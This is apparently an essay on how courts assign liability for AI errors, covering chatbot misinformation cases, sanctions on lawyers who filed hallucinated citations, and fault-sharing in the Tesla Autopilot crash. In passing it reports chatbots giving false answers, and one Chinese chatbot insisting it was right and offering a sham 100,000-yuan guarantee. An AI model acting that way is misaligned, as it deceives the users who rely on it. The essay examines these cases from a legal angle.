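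In October 2025, OpenAI added a test of "emotional reliance" to its published results for GPT-5. The test scores whether the model's replies encourage an unhealthy attachment. This is useful because a company can change the replies directly. But the score can improve without anyone measuring how attached users are, much as a chatbot can name the right illness without the patient writing it down.

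## When do courts say that the reader of a chatbot's answer should have checked it?

Courts often have to decide whether people who accepted a wrong answer should have known better, a question researchers can leave open when they count how many people accept one. When someone sues over false information from a chatbot, the company behind it tends to argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes and that people should check what it tells them.

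The legal test is called reasonable reliance, and it asks whether a person was justified in believing a statement and acting on it. It matters most in claims for negligent misrepresentation, where one party carelessly gives another false information. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out the Canadian version. The claimant must prove that:

- the defendant owed them a duty of care;
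- the defendant's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- the defendant made the statement negligently;
- the claimant reasonably relied on it;
- that reliance caused a loss.

A claimant who should have checked the statement therefore loses, however careless the defendant was. The court has to make the same judgement about what is "reasonable" that the definition of overreliance requires, but about one person on one occasion.

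In other areas of law, courts consider checking less directly. In a defamation case, a court may ask whether a reasonable reader would have taken the words as fact. In a misleading advertising case, it may ask what an average consumer would have believed. The five decisions below, from Canada, the US, China and Germany, use all of these approaches between them. None comes from a country's highest court.

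### Chatbots that answer for a business

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for a refund of the difference. The airline did not accept claims after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused to pay.

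The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have checked the answer there. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, replied that the airline had not explained why its web page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

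Air Canada said that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this amounted to arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's, although the airline is famous for arguing it and Schneier and Sanders quote it as the airline's defence.

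The decision has limited weight as a precedent on AI. It is a small-claims ruling against a company that defended itself poorly and did not supply the contract terms it relied on. Air Canada also gave no information about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, heard a case about a similar chatbot in 2026. Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, is run by two doctors known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. When someone asked its chatbot whether the doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, it answered yes, although neither had completed specialist training in that field. It also called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", which are not recognised specialist titles. Each answer ended by offering an appointment.

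The claimant was a consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment. It sued under unfair competition law, so it only had to show that the answers could mislead an average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made. It did not have to find a patient who had believed the chatbot.

Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would also read the doctors' accurate profiles on its website. The court found no basis for assuming that people fact-check chatbots. It thought many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. The court added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers generally distrusted them.

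Aesthetify also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had built it using only accurate text. The court replied that the company had enough control over the chatbot, as shown by the changes it made after the association complained. The company had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter to block the German word for "specialist".

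The court's conclusion is persuasive because the court found that the question was an obvious one for patients to ask. The quick repair alone does not prove that the company could have prevented the mistake, since blocking a known error is easier than predicting one. The court did not decide whether a company would be liable for a false answer that a user had provoked with a leading question.

The court gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

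### General-purpose chatbots

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely responded that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation. Walters, who had never used ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025.

The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Its main reasons, quoted in Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, were that Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". The think tank AEI adds that ChatGPT had warned him, more specifically, that it could not open the link he had supplied and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began.

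Riehl also did not believe the accusation. According to the ABA Journal, he found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and he never published it. OpenAI pointed out in a court filing, available from Law360, that he had called the output completely false during the chat.

The court did not have to decide whether disclaimers are enough by themselves or the reader must also disbelieve the output, because both were present. If disclaimers are enough, Goldman observes, there is little point in suing over a chatbot's defamatory output. If disbelief is also required, Walters might have had a claim against OpenAI had Riehl believed the accusation and repeated it to colleagues. The second reading seems safer, since the court's reasoning depends so much on what Riehl knew. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, notes that the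 court did not create a general test of the "reasonable AI user" and questions whether disclaimers will keep their force as people come to trust AI more.

Walters would have lost even without the disclaimers. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damage. Tedone thinks a similar claim would also be hard to win in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation. That is hard to show when the only reader did not believe the statement.

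The Hangzhou Internet Court considered a case in which a user had asked a Chinese chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted that it was right. It then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he take his claim to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

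The ruling must date from December 2025, because the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had already taken effect. Neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) gives the December date, but Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG gives January 2026.

The court dealt separately with the chatbot's promise of money and its false information about the campus. It held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make a legal commitment and the company had not used the chatbot to communicate one. It also found that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise, given how uncertain such output is. This finding on reasonable reliance, which is often the headline, concerned the promise and not the false information.

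On the false information, the court first decided that the chatbot was a service, not a product, so the user had to show that the company had been careless. If it had been a product, the company could have been strictly liable for a defect, even without fault. The court found that the company had used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy and had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently in the interface. The user had also suffered no actual harm.

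The court limited this reasoning to ordinary information services. It expected more of systems that offer healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship, and it required conspicuous warnings when a question concerns someone's safety or property.

Other Chinese rulings have gone against AI companies. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), compares the Hangzhou case with Walters's, a German case and a second Chinese case. The second Chinese case is probably the one in MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026). That ruling, on false AI output that damaged someone's reputation, fits Cai's theme of courts holding providers responsible.

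The OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) may describe the same dispute at an earlier stage. It reports that an AI feature run by the search company Baidu falsely stated that a lawyer had been sentenced to prison, and that a court ordered an apology. Neither match is certain.

### Google's summaries of search results

The Regional Court of Munich I's judgment against Google is dated 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026), and Vetrugno (2026) gives the same date in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. Two other sources date the ruling too late. Schneier and Sanders, writing in late June 2026, placed it earlier that month, and the trade magazine Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026) gives 12 June.

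The claimants were two related publishing companies. When someone typed the name of the companies' online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a summary that appears with the search results, then described the shop as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps, bills for unwanted services and frequent changes of name. The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later produced a similar overview.

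Google argued that the overview's links showed users that it summarised other people's content and let them check it, and that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this does not normally free anyone from liability for a false statement. German courts already apply the same principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and nothing in its text suggested it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to investigate. The court also noted that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

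The links would not have been a reliable check in any case. The overview's main source was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. It warned about a different business, which the overview had wrongly connected to the publishers. A hurried reader who opened the article might have taken the warning as confirmation, just as a programmer may be reassured to find that a malicious package exists.

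The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Google could also have compared the overview with its source pages. The court suggested that a company might have to check a statement only after someone complains, but the publishers had complained and Google still had not checked.

This was an interim injunction, so the court ordered Google to stop making the false claims and awarded no damages. Such an order does not require proof of fault. Google told reporters that the decision was not yet final, and Security Management reports that the company will appeal. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the Munich judgment and another German decision on AI output both depend on whether people understand the output as the provider's own statement, but the courts approach this question differently.

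### Which explanation fits the decisions?

The table compares the five decisions on three points that might explain the results. A fourth, control over the system, needs more discussion.

| Decision | Claimant | Warning to the reader | Company describing its own business? | Company liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | User | None mentioned; link to the correct rule | Yes | Yes |
| Hamm | Consumer association | None mentioned; accurate profiles elsewhere on the site | Yes | Yes |
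| Walters | Third party | Repeated, and known to the reader | No | No |
| Hangzhou | User | Welcome page, user agreement and interface | Only in the promise of money | No |
| Munich | Third party | None in the text; more information behind a menu | No | Yes |

Control over the system does not explain which companies won and which lost. OpenAI and the Chinese company ran chatbots on their own models, so they had more control than a beauty practice that hired a contractor, yet they won. Control does explain why courts refuse to treat a chatbot as an independent party, a refusal that California has put into law. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), California's 2025 statute AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but still lets them argue that someone else shares the fault.

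The cases fit better with a narrower version of the idea, that what matters is whether the company could have prevented the particular error. Aesthetify could filter one word, and Google could compare an overview with its sources. The Hangzhou court thought that people ask a general-purpose chatbot too many unpredictable questions for anyone to check every answer. In Walters's case, nobody showed what else OpenAI should have done.

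It also makes no consistent difference whether the claimant is the user or a third party, since one user and one third party won, and one of each lost. The distinction does matter for fairness, because Moffatt could have clicked on a link, while the publishers had no way to make Google's users check anything. The Munich court was concerned that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have no remedy, because no other website had made the false statement. Walters was in the same position as the publishers, but his claim failed, partly because the chatbot's user, whom he didn't know, had been careful.

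In all five cases, the companies with prominent warnings won and the others lost. But five cases are very few, and the two winners, OpenAI and the Chinese company, would probably have won without any warnings, because neither claimant had suffered a loss and both had to prove that the company was at fault.

A warning might not have helped the others either. Both German courts rejected the argument that people already know AI makes mistakes, and a short disclaimer adds little to that knowledge. The Munich court relied partly on the absence of any warning in the overview itself, so it did not decide whether a prominent one would have helped, although Security Management reports that it found a disclaimer insufficient. The court's comment about usefulness suggests that it would have been sceptical.

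The courts also disagree about what the public believes. The judges in Hamm thought that people trust computers more than they trust each other, while the Hangzhou court thought that nobody could reasonably take a chatbot's promise as a commitment. Neither view is implausible in its own case, but judges are guessing about something researchers can measure. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, about half of the responses repeated a wrong suggestion from the model. This supports the Hamm court's view of how people behave, at least on hard questions, but doesn't settle how they ought to behave.

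The remaining explanation is that companies are liable for what a chatbot says about their own business. This fits Air Canada and Hamm well. DLA Piper suggests that courts are in effect holding companies strictly liable for statements by chatbots on their websites. That description is nearly accurate, because although Moffatt formally had to prove negligence, Rivers found it without examining what the airline had done to keep its chatbot accurate.

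The Munich case shows that a company can also be liable for statements about somebody else. The Hangzhou case seems to be an exception in the other direction, because the company was not liable for the promise of 100,000 yuan even though that was a statement about its own money, like Air Canada's refund. The difference is that Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares, whereas the Chinese company had not deployed its chatbot to settle complaints. Liability seems to depend on whether a company offers the chatbot as a source for the kind of question that the person asked.

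Of the claimants in the five cases, only Moffatt believed a false answer, acted on it and lost money, and Moffatt won. Riehl and the Hangzhou user had both noticed the errors. The decisions in favour of AI companies therefore provide little support for the idea that careless readers must bear their own losses.

A harder case would be that of someone who has to pay a penalty after following a general-purpose chatbot's wrong tax advice despite a clear warning. The online shop would be in a similar position if it sued the developer of its coding assistant over the stolen records. It would have suffered a real loss, and its employee would have believed the answer, but the shop would probably also have ignored a warning.

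Courts are less sympathetic to people who pass AI output on to others. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* reports that users remain responsible for verifying what they publish, even if an AI wrote it. Judges also hold lawyers responsible for citing cases that an AI invented.

### Would liability suppress useful services?

Schneier and Sanders compare an AI system to an employee. A company is liable for mistakes in the summaries its employees write. If it could escape that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace them even when the AI was less accurate. Schneier and Sanders accept that liability might make AI lawyers or doctors unprofitable, but they see no reason for the law to protect a service that nobody can trust.

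They also estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, because tests found mistakes in about 10% of its overviews and it handles more than five trillion searches a year. This estimate is too high because it assumes that every search produces an overview. They acknowledge that most of the mistakes are harmless. But even if only a tiny fraction are defamatory, the number of victims could be large.

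The Georgia court worried about the opposite danger. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. The court replied that under such a rule, nobody could operate a large language model, however much care they took. The Hangzhou court rejected strict liability for a similar reason, saying that it would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation. Li (2026), in *Can you sue AI for lying?*, quotes a Chinese newspaper that makes the same argument and advises users to check important answers against several sources.

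The economic argument for this concern is that a company liable for every error pays for the harm its chatbot does but receives only part of the benefit. Someone who gets a correct answer about a rent dispute may save hundreds of pounds and pay the company nothing. The company might therefore stop answering legal or medical questions even if its answers did more good than harm.

Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible. The court replied that Google had offered no evidence for this, and that people can find what they need through ordinary search results without AI overviews. This second point is weak, since a service can be valuable without being essential. However, the order itself puts little burden on Google, which only has to avoid repeating a list of claims about two companies. Google's own evidence was that its system had already stopped showing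 them. The court did not impose the much heavier burden of paying damages for every false sentence.

The Munich court suggested that a duty to check might begin only with a complaint, which would keep the cost manageable. But victims would first have to discover what a chatbot is telling other people about them. Tedone points out that answers can vary from one user to the next, so many victims may never find out. A complaint would also come too late for someone like Moffatt, who bought the first ticket on the day the chatbot gave its answer.

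The comparison with an employee is strongest for a chatbot that answers questions for one business. The business knows the correct answers, can predict most of the questions and earns money when customers believe the chatbot. A general-purpose chatbot can be asked about anything, which is a good reason to ask whether the company took enough care instead of holding it liable for every error. But courts then need a standard of care, and so far they have looked to what the industry usually does. Goldman warns that OpenAI is large enough to set that standard largely by itself, so it will nearly always meet it, while smaller competitors may not.

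## Why do professionals answer for AI errors they pass on?

When a lawyer copies a chatbot's answer into a court filing, the judge, the opposing side and the client rely on the lawyer. They see only a document with the lawyer's signature, which courts treat as a promise that the lawyer has checked the contents.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or files a paper in a US federal court certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious case for changing it, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A false citation therefore counts as the signer's own statement, whoever or whatever wrote the first draft. A signer who files a citation invented by an AI breaches the rule by failing to make that inquiry.

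A reasonable check is easier to define for a lawyer's citation than for the programmer's package, because the lawyer can look the case up in an official database and nobody can add an invented case to the law reports.

Under this rule, courts also don't have to find out what the model did. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer said generative AI had not written that section, but she could not explain the citations. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the court never determined where the citations came from. It removed them and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

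### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case began with Roberto Mata's injury claim against the airline Avianca, which asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the claim as too late. Steven Schwartz wrote Mata's reply, which cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the decisions.

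Schwartz testified that his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases and that he had assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". He told the judge that he "just never thought it could be made up", and when Avianca's lawyers said they could not find most of the cases, he supposed the decisions were unpublished or hard to obtain.

Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, saw nothing improper in lawyers using a reliable AI tool. Because the court had raised the matter itself, it could impose sanctions only for bad faith, and sloppy research alone would not have been enough. Castel found that one of the lawyers, LoDuca, acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry and by lying to get more time. Another, Schwartz, had searched for one of the cited cases and failed to find it, but did not say so when the court demanded copies.

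The two lawyers had to pay a $5,000 penalty jointly with their firm, because Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. They also had to write to Mata and to the judges to whom ChatGPT had attributed its fake opinions. The lawyers' later conduct mattered at least as much as their trust in ChatGPT, which is what people usually remember about the case. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the mistake soon after Avianca pointed it out.

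### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

The High Court of Justice dealt with two English cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). In the first, a junior barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man seeking temporary housing. She denied using AI tools for her research, but later said she might have used AI-generated search summaries without realising what they were.

The court could see only two explanations: either Forey had deliberately included fake citations, or she had used AI and falsely denied it. Both would be contempt of court. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because proceedings against her alone could not cover possible failings by those who trained and supervised her. An earlier judge had already ordered Forey and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court referred her and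 the law centre's solicitor to their regulators, and cleared a paralegal who had followed instructions throughout.

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun sued a bank for £89.4 million. Of the 45 citations submitted to the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Al-Haroun had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, had trusted it. One invented decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the case, which helped convince the court that Hussain had not meant to deceive anyone. Hussain was still responsible, because a lawyer may not rely on a client for the accuracy of citations. The court referred him to his regulator too.

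The judgment compares AI research to a trainee's work, which a supervising lawyer must also check. It also extends responsibility beyond the person who signs. The court called on managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and warned that it would ask in future hearings whether they had. These people decide how a firm uses AI, so the court was addressing deployers as well as users.

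### Heavier sanctions in 2026

In June 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. It also imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. The legal data company Vaquill reports that the lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing that they had used AI. The court wrote that it might have imposed a lighter sanction if they had disclosed this and apologised at that point. Another appeals court made a similar point in February, when it fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

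These decisions give lawyers a strong reason to admit their errors quickly. It is less clear whether they encourage lawyers to check citations before filing, since a lawyer who confesses at once may expect a mild response.

### Has punishment reduced the errors?

The usual evidence is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It is not meant to count every fake citation.

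eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) records a rise from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. The total reached 2,184 on 10 October 2026, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives 2,334 on 23 November. Vaquill counted the US entries that involve a lawyer and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to early October.

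Punishment may be deterring carelessness even though the count of errors is rising, because many more lawyers now use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use grows faster than care, total errors increase even though each user has become more careful.

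Detection has probably improved as well. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains the growth, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument holds for Charlotin's own searches but not for detection in court. If the opposing lawyer and the judge missed a fake citation in 2023, there is no decision about it to find later. Judges who now look for fakes will therefore raise the recent figures but not the older ones.

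The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Some of that fall will disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but it had only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. But if the decline holds up while use is still growing, errors per user have probably dropped.

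Even then, punishment may not be the cause of the decline. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools largely explain it. The evidence on models is mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which researchers gave several models about 100 legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. OpenAI's early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse than the early GPT-4o models, with a hallucination rate of 6.57%. Newer models may do better. Vladimir Gubailovsky of the Russian magazine *TechInsider* reports a Stanford study in which the latest models hardly ever invented references.

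Punishment has not ended the problem. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools in 2026, all after the warning in *Ayinde*. Knowing the risk does not always prevent these errors either. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and still filed a brief with invented quotations. When someone pointed them out, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct his false description of the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

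Auditing court filings, whether or not anyone had complained about them, would provide better evidence. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this for science by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It found that non-existent references rose sharply after language models came into wide use, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint servers had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings could compare lawyers in places with strict and lenient penalties. Without one, the fairest conclusion is that punishment may have helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

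### Deloitte's refund

Consultants also answer for AI errors in work they sell, usually under a contract rather than through a court's power over lawyers. In 2025 Deloitte Australia produced an A$440,000 report for the Australian government's employment department on a computer system used to penalise welfare recipients. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

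Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and repaid the final instalment of its fee to the government. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed. Forey had offered the High Court a similar defence. She said her legal principles were sound even though the cases were not, and compared her citations to a wrong label on a tin with the right contents. The court replied that this missed the point. Readers use references to judge whether a report's conclusions are sound, so a report with invented references is worth less even if every conclusion turns out to be right.

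The department also relied on the report, accepting and publishing it without noticing the errors. But it was paying Deloitte partly to check the work, which is a good reason for the money to come from Deloitte.

### Is the rule fair?

Professionals are better able to catch these errors than a member of the public who asks a chatbot for advice. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a case, and Forey could have searched the National Archives' site or visited a law library. Clients pay lawyers to do this checking. Many professionals also carry liability insurance, which can compensate an injured client, although policies often exclude fines.

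These reasons do not apply to people who represent themselves, who account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted. Rule 11 covers them too, but someone who has never used a law library may be unable to make an inquiry that would be reasonable for a lawyer.

Professionals mainly complain that companies sold them the tools as reliable. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quotes the research company LexisNexis promising "hallucination-free" legal citations, and rivals making similar claims. The study tested such tools and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The tools have probably improved, but a lawyer who believed the advertising at the time had a better excuse than Schwartz.

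Lawyers can also receive AI output without knowing it. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025), which advised the law centre in *Ayinde*, points out that many search tools now have generative AI built in and that anyone on a legal team, including the client, can introduce an error. Time and money are also short. The law centre was an overstretched charity that had never routinely checked its barristers' citations. The High Court accepted this description but thought it made professional standards more important.

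Some courts make allowances for time pressure. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

Errors that look like correct work are harder to catch. Searching for a case's name exposes an invented case in a minute, but somebody has to read the decision to catch a false account of a real one. The Princeton researchers add that newer models cite more cases per document, including obscure ones that take longer to verify. If lawyers have to read them all, AI saves less time than it appears to, but skipping the reading would leave that work to the judge and the other side.

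So the objections do not excuse a lawyer who cites a case nobody on the team has opened. They work better as arguments for making the vendor share the cost. A lawyer's duty to the court does not rule this out, because a vendor can owe its customers a separate duty to describe its product honestly.

None of the sanctions described here fell on a vendor. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher behind Westlaw. The appeals court responded that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted provider sponsors the tool. A sanctions hearing could hardly have penalized the vendor, though, since Rule 11 applies to lawyers, law firms and parties to the case. A lawyer or client seeking money from a vendor would have to sue separately, perhaps over a promise in its advertising.

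Professionals who want to blame the model would first have to show which product made the error. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Courts don't need this information to punish the lawyer who signed the filing, so they have little reason to look for it.

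## How is fault shared when a product's design encourages reliance?

A sanctions hearing for a lawyer doesn't involve the maker of the AI tool, but someone injured by a product can sue the company that made it. In most American states, a jury can then divide responsibility by percentage, under a rule called comparative fault. The percentages determine how much each party pays, or how much an injured person's compensation is reduced for their own carelessness. Courts therefore don't always have to put all the blame on either the product or the person who relied on it.

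In the fullest example so far, a federal jury in Miami in August 2025 put 67% of the responsibility for a fatal crash on a driver who was using Tesla's Autopilot and 33% on Tesla.

### Defects, warnings and misuse

Under strict product liability, a claimant does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. It is enough that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A design defect is a flaw in the plan of the product, so every copy has it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, describes the two tests that Florida courts use:

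- The consumer-expectations test asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
- The risk-utility test asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

Under either test, jurors must judge the product by what was technically possible when the company made it.

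A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a danger that is not obvious. The claimant has to show that the missing warning made a difference, which is difficult if the user never read the warnings the company did give.

Manufacturers often argue that the user misused the product, but this defence is weaker when they could have foreseen the misuse. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though it was made for sitting. Overreliance on AI is similar, because a company may know that many users will stop checking a system that usually works.

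Comparative fault matters most when the injured person was also careless. Suppose a driver suffers $10 million in losses and a jury finds him 67% responsible. Some states would let him collect the other 33%, or $3.3 million. Most would give him nothing, because they bar claims by people who bear most of the fault. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver who sued Tesla and received the Miami jury's split of fault would therefore recover nothing in most state courts. The Miami claimants avoided this problem because they were bystanders.

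### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home from work with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour, where the limit was 45, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and Dillon Angulo were standing next to the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

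Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) stressed that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. In the 75 seconds before the crash, the car gave him one audible alert and four visual warnings, including a message that cruise control would not brake while his foot was on the pedal. He had also driven that road dozens of times and always braked for the stop sign himself, so he knew the car would not brake for it.

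The claimants argued that Autopilot lacked three safeguards: a way to prevent its use on unsuitable roads, a better check on the driver's attention, and automatic braking for objects outside the car's lane.

The braking argument seems the weakest. According to Tesla, no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented a crash at that speed with the driver's foot on the accelerator. The car's software detected the Tahoe, but only in a "shadow mode" that collected data and could not brake. Tesla said that braking for objects beside the road would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

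The argument about attention is stronger. Autopilot judged whether drivers were paying attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. Drivers who ignored its alerts got a "strikeout", which turned Autopilot off until they put the car in park and then back into drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had collected 23 strikeouts in the three months he had owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. An expert for the claimants said a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculation, but the judge let the jury decide.

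Tesla also pointed out that McGee's hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. This supports its claim that he was in control, but it also supports the criticism of the sensor, because he met its requirement while looking for his phone.

A longer lockout would have left McGee without Autopilot for the rest of the trip, but he might have reached for the phone anyway, as drivers of ordinary cars sometimes do. The claimants answered that Autopilot makes drivers complacent. McGee told the jury that he knew he was responsible for the car but had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake. "I do feel like it failed me," he said, according to Insurance Journal. His testimony is some evidence that he would have been more careful without Autopilot, although a driver who has killed someone has an obvious reason to put some of the blame on it.

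The owner's instructions said to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic, but McGee could still activate it on a two-lane road with a stop sign. Tesla replied that of the more than 70 models with driver-assistance systems in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 restricted where drivers could use them. Tesla considered the Cadillac a different kind of product because it also let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla therefore followed industry custom, but the Cadillac shows that a restriction was technically possible. Tesla had already decided which roads were suitable, but relied on drivers to follow its instructions. Its reasons for not blocking Autopilot on other roads were that the system follows lane markings instead of maps, and that a block would remove a useful safety feature. Tesla also says the claimants never showed that a block would save lives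 overall.

On marketing, the jury heard about statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and Marquette University Law School describes a 2016 video which said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* asserts that McGee trusted Autopilot because of Tesla's marketing. Tesla says he admitted he had not heard or read Musk's statements. The product's name may still have influenced him.

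The statements could count against Tesla even if McGee never heard them, because the consumer-expectations test concerns an ordinary consumer rather than the driver in the case. A failure-to-warn claim does depend on the driver. McGee had never opened the owner's manual, so Tesla argued that better wording in it could not have changed what he did.

Tesla said its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on the wrong roads, and had designed features to deal with this. That is good evidence that Tesla was not indifferent to safety, but it also makes it hard to call such misuse unforeseeable. Tesla's better argument is that McGee was aggressive rather than complacent, since he was speeding with his foot on the pedal.

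### How 33% became $243 million

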